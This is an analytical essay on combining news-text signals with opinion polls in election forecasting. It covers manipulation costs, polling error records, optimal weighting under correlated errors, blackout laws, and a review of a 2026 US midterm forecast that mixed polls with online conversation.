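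To raise a candidate's share from 50% to 51%, an attacker would have to add about 2% more data to either a poll or a news corpus. That means 33 fake respondents in a tied poll of 1,600 decided voters, or 41 extra mentions in a corpus with 1,000 mentions of each candidate. Eight or nine articles could supply those mentions.

The risk of deliberate distortion depends mainly on who can add data. Anyone can start a website, and a news database may collect its articles. Anyone can also apply to join an opt-in survey panel, though the panel may check who they are. But nobody can volunteer for a poll that selects telephone numbers or addresses at random, and Westwood thinks such polls are probably immune to fake respondents. *Public opinion trends in American society* likewise describes the threat as much greater when respondents can choose to join, and almost absent from face-to-face interviews.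 People in a random sample can still lie, but a campaign cannot choose which of its supporters the pollster will call. Restricting a news corpus to long-established outlets gives similar protection, because a campaign has to get past an editor to change the text.

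## Combining the text signal with polls

Manipulating one source, whether by planting news articles or faking survey responses, does not change the other. If the ordinary errors in polls and news text are also independent, an average of the two can be more accurate than either alone. The best weight for the text depends on how large each source's errors are and how often both miss in the same direction.

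### How far polls usually miss

*Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, by Jennings and Wlezien, is the widest study of how accurate polls have been. They compared daily averages of 30,916 national polls with the results of 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. The mean absolute error was close to 4 points 150 to 200 days before the vote, about 3 points at 50 days, and under 2 points on the eve of the vote. Averages of final-week polls missed by 2.1 points over the whole period and by 2.0 points since 2000. Polls did not become less accurate, even though response rates fell from more than a third to less than a tenth in the twenty years before the study.

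By this standard, the Italian text forecasts made a week before the vote were about as accurate as polls taken two to six months before an election. Their errors were 3.00 points in the first round in Rome and 3.97 points in the general election. The comparison is loose because Jennings and Wlezien left out local elections and referendums, and three of the four Italian votes were one or the other.

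Individual polls are less accurate than averages. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that American state polls had a root mean square error of 3.5 points overall, with 3.9 for governors' races, 3.7 for Senate races and 2.5 for presidential races. This measure squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count for more.

All the polls in a race share part of this error, so averaging does not remove that part. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimate that it averages about 2 points. They suggest that it arises because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar rules to guess who will vote. British polls show the same pattern. *A Moving Target?* finds that a substantial part of the variation in error across 794 campaign polls from 21 general elections is between elections. The pattern may be getting stronger in the United States, where *Electoral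 predictors of polling errors* finds that errors in 9,298 Senate polls from 1990 to 2022 became smaller but more uniform. When all the polls err in the same direction, another poll adds little, and a different kind of evidence could help more.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

American polls missed in opposite directions in the last two national elections. In 2024 they again overstated Democratic support on average, although presidential polling was better than in 2020, according to a professional review summarised in *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026). In November 2026 they understated Democratic support. Keeter (2026) concludes in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that the polls captured the direction of the election but not the size of the Democratic advantage. In Pew Research Center's first count, Democrats beat their polling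 average by at least two points in 23 of 27 races for senator or governor, and the average gap was about four points.

These figures are for the margin between two candidates. If one candidate gains two points and the other loses two, the margin moves by four, so a four-point error on the margin is roughly a two-point error on each candidate's share.

Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculates that midterm polls missed the margin by an average of 3.5 points, compared with a typical 2.8 since 1998. He ranks this as the fourth-largest miss, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. The Axios journalist Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, judges the polls more harshly, but he compares only the national House vote, using a projection from the day after the election. Morris's analysis is the better guide because it covers a wider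 set of races.

Morris blames pollsters' models of who is likely to vote. In his own September and October surveys, people who said they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14, while polls published in the last three weeks put the lead at about 9. He thinks the models that relied most on people's voting history did worst. Rothschild raises the possibility that pollsters overcorrected for undercounting Donald Trump's supporters. Nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 adjusted their samples by party or past vote, mainly to avoid that undercount. A word network would not obviously have helped in either case, since it contains no information about who will turn out.

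Choosing the right pollster would have helped much more. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five organisations' final polls in up to six close Senate races. The *New York Times*/Siena polls missed the margin by 2.10 points on average, and Emerson's by 7.15. But it was hard to know in advance which pollsters would be most accurate. InsiderAdvantage, rated A by the site VoteHub, came fourth for accuracy, while AtlasIntel, rated B, came second.

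Italian voters often switch parties, and new parties can grow quickly, which makes polling difficult. *Electoral Forecasting in Volatile Party System Settings* (2025) examines why Italian polls deviate from results and identifies biases in the polling data. If some of those biases recur, the first step is to correct the polls for them. The text signal would then have to improve on the corrected polls, which is a harder test than the one in the original study.

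### Gaps that text might fill

Fronzetti Colladon suggested using text between polls as well as during blackouts. Polls lose accuracy slowly, which weakens the case for this. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls taken a month before an election were about as accurate as those taken a week before. Morris (2026), in *The Senate is one ordinary polling miss from a blowout*, puts the typical miss of Senate polling averages 18 days before the vote at 3.7 points on the margin. This is only about a point more than his figure for polls from the last three weeks, though the two figures cover different sets of races.

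In a quiet campaign, a forecaster who repeats the last published polls loses little in a fifteen-day blackout. Text is more useful if something important happens after the polls stop, such as a resignation, a scandal or an alliance between two parties. But these events can also raise a candidate's score without raising their support.

The text signal could add more to forecasts of contests with few polls. Public polls of individual US House districts are scarce, and campaigns pay for many of them. Polls of city elections can be just as scarce. But contests with few polls often get little news coverage too, so the text signal tends to be weakest in the contests where forecasters most need it.

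Poll blackouts last fifteen days in Italy and five in Spain, while France's covers only the day before the vote and the day itself. The United States has none. Whether a ban covers a forecast computed from text depends on how the law defines a poll. The French law of 1977 defines one as a statistical inquiry that questions a sample of people, and building a word network doesn't involve questioning anyone. Italy's Law 28 of 2000 also concerns opinion polls, but AGCOM, the communications regulator, has extended the ban to other measurements of opinion that could influence voters. It is unclear whether a Semantic Brand Score is such a measurement, so an analyst should ask AGCOM before publishing one during the blackout. Fronzetti Colladon avoided the problem because he made his forecasts after the votes.

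A forecast that mixes text and polls may be legally riskier than one from text alone. The Italian ban applies even to polls taken before the ban began, and publishing a mixed forecast based mostly on old polls could count as publishing those polls again.

### How much weight text deserves

Suppose that neither the polls nor the text forecast consistently favours one side. Suppose also that the polls' errors have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, as in the American state polls, and the text forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 7. The second figure is an assumption, but it is fair to the Italian forecasts. Their average error over the general election campaign was 4.8 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 if the errors follow a bell curve. In Rome, the average error was 10.4 points, which corresponds to about 13.

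If the two errors are independent, the weights that make the combined error smallest are:

Weight on text = σp² / (σp² + σt²)

Weight on polls = σt² / (σp² + σt²)

Here σp and σt are the standard deviations of the polls' errors and the text's errors. The weight on text is 12.25 / (12.25 + 49) = 0.2, so the polls get 0.8. The text is half as accurate but gets a quarter of the polls' weight, because the formula squares the standard deviations.

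For the 2016 referendum, the last polls put Yes at 47.35% and the text forecast put it at 42.5%. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 47.35 + 0.2 × 42.5 = 46.4%. Yes won 40.9%, so the combination would have cut the polls' error from about 6.5 points to 5.5. The text forecast alone was off by only 1.6 points, but nobody could have known beforehand to rely on it entirely.

The standard deviation of the combined error is:

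√(σp² × σt² / (σp² + σt²)) = √9.8 ≈ 3.1 points

Under favourable assumptions, adding the text lowers the typical error from 3.5 points to 3.1. The gain shrinks when there are many polls. Suppose the error that all polls share has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, roughly what Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' figure implies. Averaging ten polls then gives an error with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, the best weight on text falls to 12%, and adding the text lowers the typical error by less than 0.2 points.

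### When the errors go together

The assumption of independence is doing a lot of work here. Correlation measures how closely two errors move together, from −1 to 1, and at 0 neither gives any clue to the other. With a correlation of ρ, the best weight becomes:

Weight on text = (σp² − ρσpσt) / (σp² + σt² − 2ρσpσt)

| Correlation of the errors | Best weight on text | Combined standard deviation | Estimate for Yes |
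|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3.13 | 46.4% |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 3.39 | 46.7% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 3.50 | 47.35% |
| 0.7 | −18% | 3.37 | 48.2% |

When the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the text adds nothing to the polls' accuracy. Whenever the polls are one point too high, the text is also one point too high on average, so the gap between them does not help predict the polls' error. In general, the less accurate source gets zero weight when the correlation equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which here is 3.5 / 7.

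Above that point the formula gives the text a negative weight, which moves the estimate away from the text forecast. If the text tends to err in the same direction as the polls but by more, a text forecast below the polls suggests that the polls are already too low. The arithmetic is correct, but relying on it is dangerous because it requires knowing the correlation precisely.

Independence can therefore matter as much as accuracy. A text signal with a standard deviation of 5 points adds nothing to the polls if its errors have a correlation of 0.7 with theirs. A signal with a standard deviation of 10 points and independent errors lowers the standard deviation of the combined forecast from 3.5 points to 3.3. A forecaster who already has polls should prefer the second signal, although it is far less accurate by itself.

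Errors in the text signal and the polls are probably somewhat correlated. If coverage follows the polls, their errors get into the text. Polls and articles published before voters change their minds also both miss the change. News can also affect who answers a poll. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that supporters of a trailing candidate may be less willing to respond. After a week of bad headlines, a candidate could therefore fall in the polls even though no voter has changed sides. If a rival dominated the coverage that week, the candidate's score share would fall too.

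There are too few Italian results to estimate the correlation between the polls' errors and the text's errors. In each of the two votes with two options, the polls and the text erred in the same direction. Both overstated Yes in the referendum and understated support for Virginia Raggi in the second round in Rome. If the directions were random, they would match in both votes a quarter of the time. Even with ten elections, an estimated correlation of zero would have a 95% interval of about −0.63 to 0.63, which includes the value at which the text becomes useless. Excluding a correlation of 0.5 would take about sixteen elections.

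Until there are that many, a small fixed weight is safer than an estimated one. Giving the text a 10% weight lowers the standard deviation by 0.27 points if the errors are independent and raises it by 0.05 if their correlation is 0.5. A 20% weight lowers it by 0.37 points if the errors are independent but raises it by 0.20 if their correlation is 0.5.

### Poll averages that change over time

Fixed weights don't account for the age of the polls. The last polls for the second round in Rome were about four weeks old. With the usual 80% weight on them, the combined forecast for Raggi would have been 58.8%, more than eight points below her result. If the analyst had judged those polls no more reliable than the text and split the weight equally, the forecast would have been 61.7%.

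Models that update a poll average from day to day handle age automatically. They assume that support today equals support yesterday plus a small random change, and that each poll measures support with some error. When a new reading arrives, the model moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

New estimate = old estimate + K × (new reading − old estimate)

K = V / (V + σ²)

V is the variance of the old estimate (its standard deviation squared), and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the new reading. Each day without a poll raises V, so the next reading gets more weight.

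A text forecast can enter this formula as another reading. In the referendum, the text forecast came a week after the last polls. If support usually changes by about 0.3 points a day, the variance of the poll estimate grows over that week from 12.25 to 12.88, the text gets a weight of 21%, and the estimate for Yes is 46.3%. If support changes by about a point a day, the variance grows to 19.25, the text gets a weight of 28%, and the estimate is 46.0%. The text gets more weight when opinion moves faster, but the polls get most of the weight in both cases.

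The same distortion, such as Silvio Berlusconi's excess coverage in 2018, can affect the text score every day. If the model treated fourteen daily scores, each with a standard deviation of 7 points, as independent, their combined standard deviation would appear to be only 1.9 points, and the text would get 78% of the weight, which is too much. The model therefore needs a separate term for the text's constant lean towards each candidate, which the analyst estimates while polls are still appearing. The text then contributes mainly through its changes, such as a four-point drop in a week without new polls.

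The analyst also has to decide how much of the gap between a poll and the result is polling error and how much is real change in opinion. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, warn that typical estimates of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between the poll and the election. They use a hidden Markov model, in which support changes over time and the polls are imperfect observations of it. An analyst who takes the 3.5-point figure from one set of dates should at least check whether another set gives a very different weight.

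Fronzetti Colladon cites two existing methods that combine polls with other data but don't use news text. Lewis-Beck and Dassonneville add poll averages to a prediction from economic conditions, and David Rothschild combines polls, prediction markets and underlying political conditions.

*Predicting and Interpolating State-Level Polls Using Twitter Textual Data* (2017), by Nicholas Beauchamp, was an early attempt to connect polls and text over time. Beauchamp combined about 1,200 state polls from the 2012 American presidential campaign with more than 100 million political tweets he could trace to a state. He trained a model to find the words whose use rose and fell with the polls, then tested it on polls it had not seen. The tweets followed the polls and to some extent predicted them, so the model could estimate opinion for days and states without a poll.

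Beauchamp's approach is useful for filling gaps between polls. It also doesn't assume that attention equals votes, because the model learns from the polls which words matter. But a model trained to reproduce polls also reproduces their errors. If every poll in a state overstates the Democrat's support by three points, the text estimate will probably do the same. It can help keep a poll average current during a polling blackout, but it cannot be expected to reveal errors already in the average.

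### A mixed forecast of the 2026 midterms

Psifos Advisory Group, a consultancy in Newark, published a forecast of ten American races that combined polls with online conversation. IANS's *Forecast brief shows Democrats having midterm edge in US House and Senate* (2026), a news agency report from the day of the vote, describes the method. Psifos started with the last presidential vote in each seat and adjusted it for the national mood, incumbency and the primaries. It added polls, giving more weight to large and recent ones and less to those from partisan pollsters. It then judged whether posts on twelve platforms were for or against each candidate, and corrected for each platform's usual lean.

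Psifos covered eight statewide races and two House districts, and forecast the winner correctly in seven of the statewide races. It correctly favoured the Democrats for the Senate in Texas, Ohio, North Carolina, Georgia and Michigan and for governor of Georgia, and the Republican Ashley Moody in Florida. (CBS News projected Abdul El-Sayed as the winner in Michigan.) It was wrong about Iowa, where it gave the Republican Ashley Hinson a 62% chance but the Democrat Josh Turek won.

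Seven out of eight is less impressive when compared with the polls. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the final polling averages and early counts for five of the races.

| Race | Psifos favoured | Final polling average | Early count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate | Democrat | Democrat +2.6 | Democrat +12.1 |
| North Carolina, Senate | Democrat | Democrat +11.0 | Democrat +19.6 |
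| Georgia, Senate | Democrat | Democrat +8.6 | Democrat +18.0 |
| Georgia, governor | Democrat | Democrat +0.3 | Democrat +8.6 |
| Iowa, Senate | Republican | Tied | Democrat +4.1 |

The mixed forecast was no better at picking winners than free sources. Anyone who followed the polling averages would have picked the same four winners and had no favourite in Iowa. In Ohio, the final polls from *The New York Times* and Siena, AtlasIntel, YouGov and InsiderAdvantage all had the Democrat ahead. Commander (2026) reports in *Forecaster shifts 9 Senate races as Nate Silver touts Democratic polls* that analysts at Inside Elections also leaned towards the Democrats in Georgia, Ohio and Texas five days before the vote.

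The two vote shares in the news agency report allow a finer comparison. In Iowa, Psifos forecast 51.3% of the two-party vote for Hinson, and she won about 47.9%, so the forecast was 3.4 points too high. The tied polling average implied 50%, which was 2.1 points too high. In Florida, Psifos forecast 53.0% for Moody. She had about 50.8% of the two-party vote with more than 90% of votes counted, based on figures in *Ashley Moody Defeats Angie Nixon for Florida Senate Seat* (Ertelt, 2026), so that forecast was about 2.2 points too high.

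Both errors favoured the Republicans, as most of the polls' errors did, so including the online conversation did not keep the forecast from making the same kind of error, at least in these two states. The conversation may not have caused the error either. Iowa voted heavily for Trump in 2024, and a forecast that starts from the last presidential vote would lean Republican there whatever people wrote online. Separating the effect of the conversation from that of the past vote would require running the same forecast without the conversation.

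Psifos acknowledged that the weight it gave to online conversation had no track record, and that it had only one older poll for New Jersey's 7th district and none for Minnesota's 5th. It left online conversation out of the Minnesota forecast because one candidate attracted 46 posts for every one about the other. That was sensible, but it left the forecast with neither polls nor text.

It also specified in advance how to test whether a hostile online campaign reduces a candidate's vote, with a two-point threshold in the Minnesota district and Michigan. Setting the rule beforehand was good practice, but in Pew's first count, Democrats beat their polls by at least two points in 23 of 27 races, so a gap of that size in Michigan would be weak evidence of any online effect.

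Eight races are too few to measure the method's accuracy well. If the races were independent, seven correct calls out of eight would be compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from 47% to over 99%. But they were not independent, because one national swing affected nearly all of them. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of the 22 Senate races that Morris examined, so a forecast that leaned towards the Democrats everywhere would have looked accurate for that reason alone.

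Detecting the benefit of adding text is even harder. In the favourable example above, where text lowers the standard deviation from 3.5 points to 3.1, a researcher would need about 140 independent races for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the polls and the combination. A single election night cannot provide that many independent races, however many seats are contested, because the seats share forecast errors. Psifos and others could start collecting the data by publishing two forecasts for every race, one with the online conversation and one without, and scoring both after each election.
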